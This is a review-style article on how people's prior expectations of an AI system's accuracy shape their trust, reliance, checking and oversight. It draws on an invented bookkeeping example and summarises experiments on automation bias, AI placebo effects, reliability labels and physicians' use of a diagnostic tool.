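# How users' prior expectations of AI competence shape reliance and oversight

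## Expectation, trust, reliance and how they are measured

People usually have some idea of how good an AI system is before they use it. They get this idea from advertising, the model's name, a published accuracy figure, or their beliefs about computers in general. It affects how much they trust the system, how much of its work they check, which mistakes they catch, and whether they later change their minds. Researchers in several fields have studied parts of this process, but they do not always define "trust" and "reliance" the same way.

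Suppose two bookkeepers, Marta and Joel, ask the same AI assistant whether a supplier's invoice is exempt from sales tax, and it wrongly says yes. Marta has read the vendor's claim that the assistant is 98% accurate and believes it. Joel has heard a colleague complain about the assistant and expects it to be right about 70% of the time. These figures are part of their prior expectations. A prior expectation is what a person believes, before using a particular system, about how often and on which tasks it will be right. The perfect automation schema is a broader belief that machines in general perform almost without error. If Marta holds it, the vendor's claim will not seem bold to her.

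Trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Marta trusts the assistant with the invoice and Joel is wary, as their expectations would suggest. But trust does not always match expectation. Marta could believe the 98% figure and still dislike leaving a tax question to a machine.

Then each of them decides whether to check. Suppose looking up the rule takes ten minutes and always shows whether the answer is right, and correcting a wrongly booked invoice takes two hours. Marta expects to lose an average of 0.02 × 120, or 2.4 minutes, by accepting an answer unchecked, so checking looks like a waste of time to her. Joel expects to lose 0.30 × 120, or 36 minutes, so checking looks worthwhile to him. In general, a check saves time on average when (1 − p) × L > c, where p is the expected accuracy, L is the time lost by accepting an error and c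 is the time the check takes. Here the break-even point is an expected accuracy of about 92%. Few people do this calculation at work, but it shows how a person's belief about accuracy can determine whether they check an answer before they have even looked at it.

Marta accepts the assistant's answer and books the invoice as exempt. Joel looks up the rule and rejects the answer. Reliance is accepting a system's output or acting on it, and overreliance is accepting a wrong output, as Marta did. If the assistant had been right, Joel's rejection would have been underreliance.

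Joel caught the error, but he may not understand the assistant better than Marta does. Calibration is the match between how reliable a person believes a system to be and how reliable it is. If the assistant gets 85% of such questions right, Marta's belief is 13 points too high and Joel's is 15 points too low, so his is less well calibrated than hers.

A missed error also does not prove that Marta was complacent. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. At 85% accuracy, not checking would lose her 18 minutes on average, so on these numbers she did check too little. If the true accuracy were 98%, she would have been right to skip the check, even though she would have missed the same error.

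Critics of the term "complacency" make the same point about air traffic control, according to SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site. They argue that calling a controller complacent requires showing that the controller looked less often than was optimal, and that the optimal rate is very hard to define.

Automation bias is a different failing, in which people let an automated recommendation replace their own search for and weighing of evidence. It can happen even when the evidence is in front of them. If Marta had opened the tax rule, seen that it excluded this supplier, and still booked the invoice as exempt because the assistant had said so, she would have shown automation bias even though she had checked. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both failings, researchers had typically treated them separately.

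What happens after a decision depends on whether the user then gets outcome feedback, which is information on whether the system's answer was right. Joel got the equivalent from the rule book. Marta may get it from an auditor in six months, or never, and until then she has no reason to revise her estimate of 98%. Suppose both eventually learn that 85 of 100 answers were right. Disconfirmation is the gap between what a person expected and what they experienced. Marta's is negative because the assistant did worse than she expected, and Joel's is positive because it did better than he expected, though both saw the same record.

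If their firm makes Joel responsible for reviewing the assistant's entries, it has set up human oversight, which means relying on a person to notice and correct an AI system's errors. This oversight formally exists whether or not Joel opens the rule book.

### Lee and See's account of trust

Lee and See did much to separate trust from reliance in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They found that earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act, or a state of being at risk. To distinguish these, they borrowed a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may therefore trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch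 it on, a case that cannot be described if trust is defined as the act of relying.

Lee and See also say that before people have any direct experience with automation, their trust comes from reputation, gossip and their general readiness to trust, which matters most when the situation is ambiguous. Trust can be based on information about the automation's performance (what it does), process (how it works) or purpose (why someone built it). Trust based on several of these kinds of information can be quite stable, but trust based on only one can be fragile, and Marta's is based on a single performance figure.

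They apply the word calibration to trust itself, comparing its level with the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short can lead to disuse, terms they take from the engineering psychologists Parasuraman and Riley. Trust also needs resolution, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, so that it reflects how capable the system is at a particular function and time. For example, an assistant might get 98% of sums right and 72% of exemption questions, for an average of 85%. A user who expects 85% on both is right about the average but underestimates the assistant on sums and overestimates it on exemption questions.

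### Low trust, high reliance

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that trust does not guide reliance closely enough for one to be inferred from the other. It reports interviews of 60 to 75 minutes with eight graduate students in computer science, who compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering questions. Each pair had one explanation from a human source and one from an AI system, and some explanations were correct while others were deliberately wrong. The students first saw the pairs without source labels, then with true or swapped labels, and talked through their reasoning as they chose.

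The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them for help because they were afraid of looking incompetent. They distrusted AI, saying it invented facts and was weak at math, but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One said, "I use it way more than I probably should." Another called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option when stuck at two in the morning.

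Eight interviews can show that some people's reliance does not match their trust, but not how common this is. Pal and colleagues suggest that the two may operate independently in education, which is a lot to infer from eight students from one discipline describing their own habits. Their study also counts any use of a source as "reliance". The student who admitted to overusing AI also mentioned being able to check it privately, and someone who constantly consults an assistant and checks what it says is not necessarily overrelying on it. The mismatch between trust and reliance fits Lee and See's scheme, since availability and embarrassment are circumstances that can affect whether people act on their attitudes. It does mean that making people more sceptical of an AI system may not change their use of it.

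### Measuring each step

The simplest way to measure people's expectations of a system is to ask them to estimate its accuracy as a percentage. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants reviewed images in three rounds of 30 and estimated the system's accuracy after each round, without counting. To measure prior expectations, the question must be asked before first use, because later answers also reflect experience with the system.

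Some researchers pay participants for accurate estimates. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a registered trial with object-counting tasks, uses a quadratic scoring rule. In the simplest version of such a rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability that the system is right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the system is right and 0 if it is wrong. Participants minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the system is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, if they say 70%, and about 0.29 if they say 98%.

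In trust questionnaires, users rate how much they agree with statements. Honeycutt and colleagues used three, on a seven-point scale: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs match those of a highly competent person, and that it is easy to follow what it does. The first two mostly concern accuracy and the third concerns understanding, so a combined score can hide which of them changed. Longer scales include a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, which has a three-item short form. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, a high or low trust score is not enough to show that a user has good judgment. Researchers also need to know whether the user's trust changes with evidence about the system and whether the user's actions suit the risk.

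Measuring reliance requires a record of what people did. The usual starting point is agreement, the share of a system's answers that a person accepts, but it means little without separate figures for right and wrong answers. In an invented example, Marta and Joel each ask the assistant 100 yes-or-no questions, and it gets 85 right and 15 wrong. When either of them rejects an answer, they choose the opposite one.

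| | Marta | Joel |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84 | 68 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 1 | 17 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 3 | 12 |
| All answers accepted | 96 | 71 |
| Correct final decisions | 87 | 80 |

Marta accepts 12 of the 15 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 80%, and rejects about 1% of the right ones. Joel's rates are 20% and 20%. He catches four times as many errors as Marta but makes fewer correct decisions overall, because he rejects so many right answers. If accepting a wrong answer does twice the harm of rejecting a right one, Joel's mistakes do less harm in total, 23 units against Marta's 25. A study that reports only overreliance would make Joel look better however the harms of the two mistakes compare.

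*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of following the system's recommendation and treats the ability to tell good advice from bad separately. Suppose 85 of a system's 100 answers are right. A user who accepts 85 answers at random would accept about 13 wrong ones, but would have the same level of reliance as a user who accepts exactly the 85 right ones.

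Even agreement with wrong advice doesn't prove reliance, since Marta might have booked some of those 12 invoices wrongly without any help. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. Studies therefore use a two-step design, in which people answer, see the advice, and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 200, hears 300 and settles on 250 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

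Switching to the AI's advice is not always correct, so Raees and Papangelis also describe two measures that account for correctness. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's advice when their initial answer is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their initial answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. A user who switches in 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps their answer in 4 of 10 of the second scores 0.75 and 0.4, which suggests that they follow the AI's advice too readily.

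The same design works when the advice comes through conversation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers recorded changes in both answers and confidence, since a change in confidence can reveal the advisor's influence on someone who keeps the same answer. The drawback of any two-step design is that it makes people think about the question before they get advice, which Marta never did with her invoice.

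Willingness to pay measures reliance before the AI has given an answer to accept. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, let participants bid to use an AI tool that would earn them $0.50 if it drew a diagram correctly. A computer then picked a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and used the tool. The best bid is one's true valuation, because a higher bid risks paying more than the chance is worth and a lower bid risks missing a good deal. For a person indifferent to risk, that valuation is the expected success rate times $0.50. This comes to 49 cents for someone with Marta's expectation and 35 cents for someone with Joel's. Real bids also reflect dislike of risk and participants' confidence in their own prompting, since they wrote the tool's instructions themselves.

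### Three research traditions

Information-systems researchers who study how people adopt software usually measure satisfaction and continued use. Expectation-confirmation models explain these outcomes partly by the gap between expected and experienced performance. After some months, these researchers would ask Marta and Joel how the assistant compared with their expectations and whether they planned to keep using it. Marta might well be more satisfied than Joel, particularly if there has been no audit.

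Human-factors researchers have worked mostly on aircraft, ships and industrial plants, where automation runs continuously while a person supervises it. They study how well that person monitors the system and which failures go unnoticed, including in complacency experiments. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Automation-bias trials study these biased decisions.

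Studies of people using language models mostly measure whether users accept the model's answers. Some also record whether users check them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tracked clicks on sources, time on task and follow-up questions alongside reliance and accuracy. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) object that accept-or-reject measures suit systems that give a single verdict. A chat answer can be partly right, and a user may keep its argument but drop its conclusion, or absorb its framing over several turns. They propose measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft and whether the user reached their goal. Records of real conversations capture more natural behaviour than laboratory tasks do, but according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) they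 reveal little about users' private beliefs and later decisions. A log of Marta's session, for example, would not show whether she checked the rule book after reading the assistant's answer.

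## What people believe about AI before they use a system

Many people have expectations of a new AI assistant even without a vendor's figures or a colleague's complaint to go on. They may know only that it is an AI, or have also read a line about what it does. They draw on their beliefs about machines, other AI systems they have used, and whatever the description brings to mind. These expectations can be too high or too low. In some experiments, people expected to do better with the help of an AI that did not exist. In another, doctors gave less weight to an AI tool than to a routine urine test, although the researchers had set both to the same accuracy.

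### Beliefs carried over from other systems

Most Americans now come to a new AI system having already used another. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that only 11% of US adults used AI chatbots daily, up from 6% in 2024. It also found that the public remained sceptical of AI.

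Software developers use AI more than most people but tend to doubt its accuracy. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries to its 2025 survey. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, including only 3% who trusted it highly. Yet 84% used the tools or planned to, and 47% used them every day. ADTmag also quotes another Stack Overflow figure for trust in accuracy, 29%, down from 40% in earlier years. Developers complained most about answers that were almost right.

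These figures are an imperfect measure of prior expectations, because many of the developers were judging tools they already used, as those tools were in mid-2025. They still bring this attitude to the next product, even if it is much better. "Distrust" also does not imply a particular expected accuracy. A programmer might expect nine suggestions in ten to be right and still distrust them all, because the wrong one compiles, looks fine and takes an afternoon to fix.

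### A general belief in flawless machines

Some people expect more of machines in general than others do. Human-factors researchers had long suspected that people with a perfect automation schema lose trust especially sharply when automation fails, but had no way to identify them. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire for this purpose. Its two parts measure high expectations of automation's performance and all-or-none thinking, roughly the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all.

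In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with automated aids that made mistakes, and reported their trust. The questionnaire's two parts, high expectations and all-or-none thinking, were largely unrelated. Only all-or-none thinking was associated with a greater loss of trust after errors, so Merritt and colleagues suggested that it may represent the schema best. The usual definition, however, mostly describes high expectations. Marta could expect 98% accuracy and not be troubled by two mistakes in a hundred. A more pessimistic colleague could doubt that the assistant will work and still treat a single mistake as proof that it is broken.

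Gibson, Capiola and colleagues found that the questionnaire by Merritt and colleagues had poor internal consistency: people's answers to questions about the same thing were not closely related. They wrote a new version with acceptable reliability, but it was only about as good as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they would endorse its use. Both questionnaires also ask about automated systems in general, though someone may well expect near-perfection from an autopilot and not from a chatbot. Merritt and colleagues wrote theirs years before chatbots built on language models were in common use.

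### Metaphors and motives

A description can shift expectations without mentioning accuracy. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to plan a trip with a travel bot. They told four groups that the bot was modelled after a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant", and gave a fifth group no metaphor. Separate raters had already scored the metaphors for competence and warmth. The bot was actually a customer-support worker who typed the replies without knowing which metaphor the participant had seen.

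Before the chat, participants rated how usable they expected the bot to be, including whether it would frustrate them or need too much correcting. On a five-point scale, the average was 2.41 with a low-competence metaphor, 3.10 with a high-competence one and 2.99 with none. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people expect a lot of conversational AI by default, but 2.99 is the middle of the scale. The ratings better support the narrower claim that comparing the bot to a professional raised expectations barely more than giving no metaphor, while comparing it to a child or a teenager lowered them by more than half a point. The finding also dates from 2020, before most people had used a language model.

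After the chat the order reversed. People who had seen a low-competence metaphor rated the bot's usability higher than those who had seen a high-competence one (4.02 against 3.58), and they were more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42), although the same human workers had operated the bot for everyone. In another experiment, however, people deciding whether to try a bot preferred ones that sounded competent and warm. Describing a product modestly may therefore attract fewer users but leave them more satisfied.

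Human-like presentation can make people expect a system to be warmer without making them expect it to work better. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found female-voiced agents friendlier but less intelligent. In their own experiment, warmer metaphors made people expect a warmer bot but not a more usable one.

Warmth seems to matter more when the task is emotional support. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) studied the effect of telling people about a chatbot's motives before they use it. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked with a mental-health companion for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that it cared about their well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive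 them. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

The group that had heard the chatbot was caring rated its mental-health advice more highly. In Lee and See's terms, information about purpose had changed people's view of performance. That is not unreasonable, since caring is arguably part of being a good companion, though it isn't part of being good at booking flights. However, the researchers measured perceptions and did not test whether the advice was good.

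People were twice as likely to believe the favourable description of the chatbot as the unfavourable one. Of those told that it was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those told that it would try to deceive them. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, suggested that telling people to be suspicious may just make them more suspicious in general. If so, some of them may have doubted the warning itself.

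The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, its replies became warmer in turn, and the difference grew as the conversation went on. Scientific American reported that this did not happen with ELIZA. A user's expectations of a language model can therefore partly produce the behaviour that seems to confirm them, at least in tone.

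### Expecting help from an AI that does not exist

Researchers can study the effect of believing in an AI by telling people they have one's help when they don't. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, borrowed this method from drug trials, where some patients take a pill with no active ingredient. Their participants had 45 seconds to rearrange each set of scrambled letters into an English word. The researchers told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them, but the difficulty was never adjusted.

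Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people for their first experiment and kept 255, excluding the others mostly because they had misunderstood the instructions. One group expected no help. A second expected easier puzzles after wrong answers and harder ones after right answers. A third watched themselves on webcam while a neural network supposedly read their heart rate and facial expressions. Before starting, everyone rated whether they would do better than the other groups. The group expecting the puzzles to adjust to their answers was significantly more optimistic than the group expecting no help. The webcam group was not, but Kosch and colleagues found the data too weak to rule out an effect.

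The result was clearer in the second experiment, where participants expected to solve about three more puzzles with the supposed webcam AI than without it. Of the 100 recruits, 75 remained, and each did 40 puzzles with the AI and 40 without it, in varying order.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, tried to lower people's expectations of an AI. They attached electrodes to participants' hands, supposedly so that the AI could track their stress and adjust the pace of the task. Participants had to identify which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Some had read that the AI was "reliable" and had improved earlier users' performance. Others had read that it was "unreliable" and "risky", and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Both groups, 64 people in the final sample,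 thought they did better with the AI switched on, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups. They call this an AI performance bias.

The table compares people's estimates of their scores with their actual scores, with reported percentages converted into numbers of correct answers. For Kloft and colleagues' study, the estimates are averages of those made before and after the task.

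| | Believed score with AI | Believed score without AI | Actual score with AI | Actual score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment (40 puzzles) | 24.4 | 21.1 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Kloft and colleagues (200 letters) | 142 | 130 | 180 | 179 |

In the puzzle experiment, people on average predicted their performance with the AI almost exactly, but they wrongly thought they would do worse without it. In the letter experiment, they underestimated their performance both with and without the AI, and expected the AI to add about 13 correct answers when the real difference was between one and two.

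Kosch and colleagues use "placebo effect" to mean that people still thought they had done better with the AI after using it, not that believing in the AI made them perform better. Their ratings fell once they had tried the puzzles, but by about as much with the AI as without it, so they still rated themselves higher with the AI. Actual performance did not differ significantly between conditions in either experiment.

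Kosch and colleagues found that people who expected a larger benefit from the webcam AI also tended to show a larger one, with a correlation of 0.28. They treat this as partial evidence that expectations affect performance. But participants gave their estimates before each round, and half of them did the AI round second. Practice could have raised both their confidence and their scores, which would produce a correlation even if expectations had no effect.

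Kloft and colleagues did find a tiny difference in performance. With the AI supposedly on, people answered 90.07% of trials correctly instead of 89.35%, and took 604 milliseconds instead of 611. Practice had a larger effect on speed, as people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The researchers also fitted a model of decision-making in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to choose. Based on this model, people seemed to gather evidence faster when they believed the AI was on, and to wait for slightly more of it. Greater confidence or care might explain this. People produced the gain themselves, since neither study gave them any AI output to accept, check or reject. The gain therefore doesn't show how well they would work with a real AI that is sometimes wrong.

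The negative description did not remove people's optimism about the AI, but it may still have lowered their expectations. Kloft and colleagues could not tell, because no group had read a neutral description. They then ran an online study in which all 90 participants in the final sample read the negative description. About half could continue regardless of how they answered a quiz on it, while the rest had to get every question right. The first group expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. The second expected about 3 more, which the researchers could not distinguish from none. Much of the optimism about accuracy therefore seems to have come from people who had not taken in the warning.

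Even participants who had to understand it expected to be faster and do better overall with the AI. Many participants explained their answers by saying that an AI is meant to help. One based their expectation on other AI models, saying, "I have no doubt that this one will do the same."

### An AI result against a familiar test

Professionals who already have a good tool can react quite differently. In late 2025, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich gave 372 Danish primary care physicians six written cases of suspected urinary tract infection (*AI adoption by human experts*, 2026). For each case, the physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the probability again. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw results from a dipstick, a strip that detects signs of infection in urine. The others saw results from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted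 the laboratory result from the patient's medical history and the dipstick.

The researchers gave both sources a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so 80% of infected patients test positive, as do 40% of uninfected patients. A positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient, so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely in an infected patient (20% against 60%), so it divides the odds by three. A physician who starts with a 50% estimate of infection should raise it to 67% after a positive result or lower it to 25% after a negative one, whichever source the result comes from.

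Physicians who saw dipstick results moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Those who saw AI results moved theirs by 7.6 points less on average, or 41% less. About 34% of the physicians with the AI tool largely ignored it, changing their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. The physicians who used the AI tool gave its positive results as much weight as others gave to positive dipstick results.

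Even they adjusted too little after negative AI results. Huang and colleagues estimate that, across all the physicians, a negative dipstick would lower a physician's probability estimate from 50% to about 23%, close to the correct 25%, but a negative AI result would lower it only to about 35%. This carried over into treatment, where physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 38% less likely to drop the plan after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

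Before the experiment, the physicians estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50% on average, so the AI tool's stated accuracy was better than their estimate for the dipstick. The effect was nearly the same among physicians who had rated the dipstick below the stated figures, so overestimating the dipstick is unlikely to explain it.

More than 80% of the physicians knew of generative AI and most considered it helpful, but familiarity with it, age and gender did not predict whether a physician would use the diagnostic tool. Physicians from clinics that did a lot of consulting by email and video used the tool more. In written comments, physicians who used it tended to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on, while those who ignored it tended to mention general scepticism or difficulty seeing how it reached its result. "I don't trust AI yet," one wrote. Nobody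 mentioned legal liability, which Huang and colleagues think may reflect Denmark's compensation system, which does not hold individual doctors responsible for injuries.

### When the label raises expectations and when it lowers them

These findings conflict partly because people were comparing the AI with different things. Participants in the sham experiments compared it with no help at all, while the Danish physicians in effect compared it with a test from their daily work. The physicians still moved their estimates by about 11 points on average after an AI result, so most of them did expect it to be informative. A doctor could consistently believe that a diagnostic AI is better than no help but worse than a dipstick.

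What a belief commits a person to also matters. A person can expect to solve a few more puzzles without giving anything up or contradicting what they already think. But accepting a diagnosis can mean abandoning one's own reading of the symptoms and withholding an antibiotic from someone who may need it. People can be optimistic about working with an AI and still doubt any particular thing it tells them. The developers in the Stack Overflow survey fit this pattern, since many of them used AI tools while distrusting the accuracy of the output.

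Opacity is a less convincing explanation, although the physicians who ignored the tool often complained that it was opaque. In Kosch and colleagues' first experiment, a rule that participants could understand raised expectations significantly, while the opaque webcam AI did not. But the two groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the same webcam story did raise expectations in the second experiment, when each participant could compare it directly with having no help.

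Expertise might also matter, since physicians know a great deal about infections but nobody is an expert at recognizing letters shown for a twentieth of a second. None of these experiments gave the same task to both experts and novices, so they cannot establish whether it does.

The largest uncertainty about the Danish result is how much of it is due to AI as such. The AI tool was new to the physicians, whereas they had learned in training how to read a dipstick, including the rule that a negative result is good evidence against infection. They had no such rule for the AI tool and treated its positive and negative results as about equally informative. That looks more like inexperience than prejudice against machines, though it does not explain why a third of the physicians hardly responded to the tool at all. Giving another group an equally unfamiliar laboratory test, with the same stated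 accuracy and no mention of AI, would show how much of the 41% is due to the AI label.

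## What happens when a system is described as better or worse than it is

To test how long a first impression lasts, researchers tell people that a system is better or worse than it is, then let them work with it. In most of these experiments, the description still had some effect on people's opinions of the system afterwards. It had less effect on how they used the system, and often none on the quality of their work.

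Szajna and Scamell (1993), in *The Effects of Information System User Expectations on Their Performance and Perceptions*, led some users to expect too much of an information system, some too little, and some roughly what it could deliver, then followed them over time. The realism of users' expectations was associated with their satisfaction with the system, but not with the quality of their decisions. On this evidence, measuring expectations before a system is installed, which some researchers had hoped would predict its success, might help predict whether users will like the system, but not whether they will make better decisions with it.

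A colleague's complaint, like the one Joel heard, may work the same way as an official description. In *An Empirical Study of Peer Influence on User Attitudes, Behavior, and Performance*, Galletta, Ahuja and colleagues ran a deception experiment on novices learning a task and found evidence that word of mouth affected the novices' attitudes.

### Claims about reliability

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) gave people doing two tasks at once an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. They told one group that the aid was 90% reliable, another 75% and a third 60%. They ran two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four.

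At first, people believed what they had heard about the aid's reliability. Those who had heard 90% judged it about correctly after the first day, but those who had heard 60% underestimated it throughout each experiment, even the four-day one.

The groups nevertheless used the aid in much the same way, and their use mostly stayed level or grew with experience. This can happen because different beliefs can lead to the same decision. In the invoice example, checking saves time whenever the expected accuracy is below about 92%, so people who expected 60%, 75% or 90% would all check.

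A description can affect how people use a system at first. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, first tested how easily descriptions change expectations. They asked 53 students how often automated systems in general work as intended, and the average answer was close to 90%. About ten minutes later, the students read either a flattering or an unflattering description of a particular warehouse system. Those who read the flattering one expected the system to work 95% of the time, and those who read the unflattering one expected 72%.

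In the main experiment, 60 younger and 60 older adults managed an imaginary warehouse. They matched package labels while an automated system told them when each truck was full. They could look inside a truck to check, but they had to stop matching labels to do so. One group read that the system was an untested prototype, likely to make some errors. Another read that it was a proven product that should make none. The system was actually right 90% of the time for everyone during the first three blocks, which lasted about 20 minutes each.

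In the first block, younger adults who thought the system was proven depended on it 58% of the time, compared with 40% for those who thought it was a prototype. Among older adults, the description made little difference. From the second block on, it had no significant effect in either age group, and Mayer and colleagues conclude that such effects fade within 20 to 30 minutes.

The evidence that the effect fades is weaker than the evidence for the initial effect. In the third block, younger adults with the "proven" system still followed 58% of its alerts, while those with the "prototype" followed 48%. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

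The type of system and task may matter too. In an earlier luggage-screening experiment described by Mayer and colleagues, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) called the same aid an "expert" or a "novice". The label made no difference when the aid was 90% reliable, but when it was 70% reliable, people at first depended more on the "expert", then depended on it less as it made errors. Mayer and colleagues suggest that their own participants were too busy to notice how reliable the warehouse system was, so they relied on its description for longer.

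### Expecting particular kinds of error

A third group in the warehouse experiment read that the system was very reliable but could make errors, either false alarms (reporting a full truck when the truck wasn't full) or misses (failing to report a full truck). Their expectations of its performance were about as high as the "proven" group's. Yet the younger ones depended on it only 35% of the time in the first block, about as little as people who thought they had a prototype.

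Two people who expect the same accuracy can still behave differently if one has a clear idea of how the system might fail. Mayer and colleagues suggest that learning about the system's errors made people better at noticing them, so that they underestimated the system. It may also just have given them a reason to look for errors. The description that mentioned errors differed from the others in several ways, including its lack of a company history, so the experiment can't show which part made people cautious.

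With experience, people learned to doubt alerts from a system that gave false alarms. The system's errors were all false alarms for half of the participants and all misses for the other half. In the first block, younger adults went along with 47% of alerts when the system gave false alarms and 68% when it did not. By the third block, they went along with 35% and 72%. But people did not learn to doubt the system when it gave no alert. Those whose system sometimes failed to report a full truck relied on the absence of an alert about as often as those whose system always reported one.

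An exaggerated description might hinder this learning. Mayer, Fisk and colleagues (2006) found in *Don't Let Me Down* that people with neutral expectations of an automated collision-avoidance system began adjusting to its type of error, whereas people with high or low expectations did not. The later warehouse experiment doesn't support this, since people adjusted to false alarms to a similar degree whichever description they had read.

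### True accuracy figures that don't match experience

A true claim can set the wrong expectation. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people online to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and could then change their own. The researchers told some participants that the model's accuracy on an earlier data set was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and gave others no figure.

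All four figures were true. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies, and the models made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, about 80% of which were correct. Differences between the groups therefore came from the stated accuracy, not the advice.

Over the first 20 dates, people who had seen a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than people who had seen a lower figure or none. Everyone then saw their own score and the model's, which was 80%. The stated accuracy still had an effect over the next 20 dates, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched, down from 6.1%. Paying a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

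Yin and colleagues then varied how well the model did on the dates that people saw. When it got all of them right, people who had been shown a stated accuracy of 90% still followed it more after this feedback than people who had been shown 60%. When it got only 55% right, they found no difference between these groups. In a third experiment, however, the model also got 55% right, and people who had been shown 90% followed it more than people who had been shown 50%. A poor record therefore reduces the effect of a high stated accuracy but may not remove it.

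Learning that the model had done worse than its stated accuracy did not make people follow it less. Even people told that it was 95% accurate agreed with it slightly more often after learning that it had scored 80%. Only 3.4% of participants had done as well as the model, so nearly all of them still had good reason to take its advice. Yin and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggests that people mostly compared the model's score with their own. The exception was a model with a stated accuracy of 90% that scored 55%. People who had scored below 55% themselves did not follow it significantly more after learning its score, so a large enough gap between a model's stated accuracy and its score may put people off advice that would help them.

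Participants learned the model's accuracy from a summary screen, rather than being told after each date whether it was right. This gave them a second number to compare with the first. Chatbot users seldom get such clear feedback.

### One language model, several descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, studied what happens without such a screen. They gave each of 162 online workers in the United States one of six language models. Three were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Newer models have since replaced all six.

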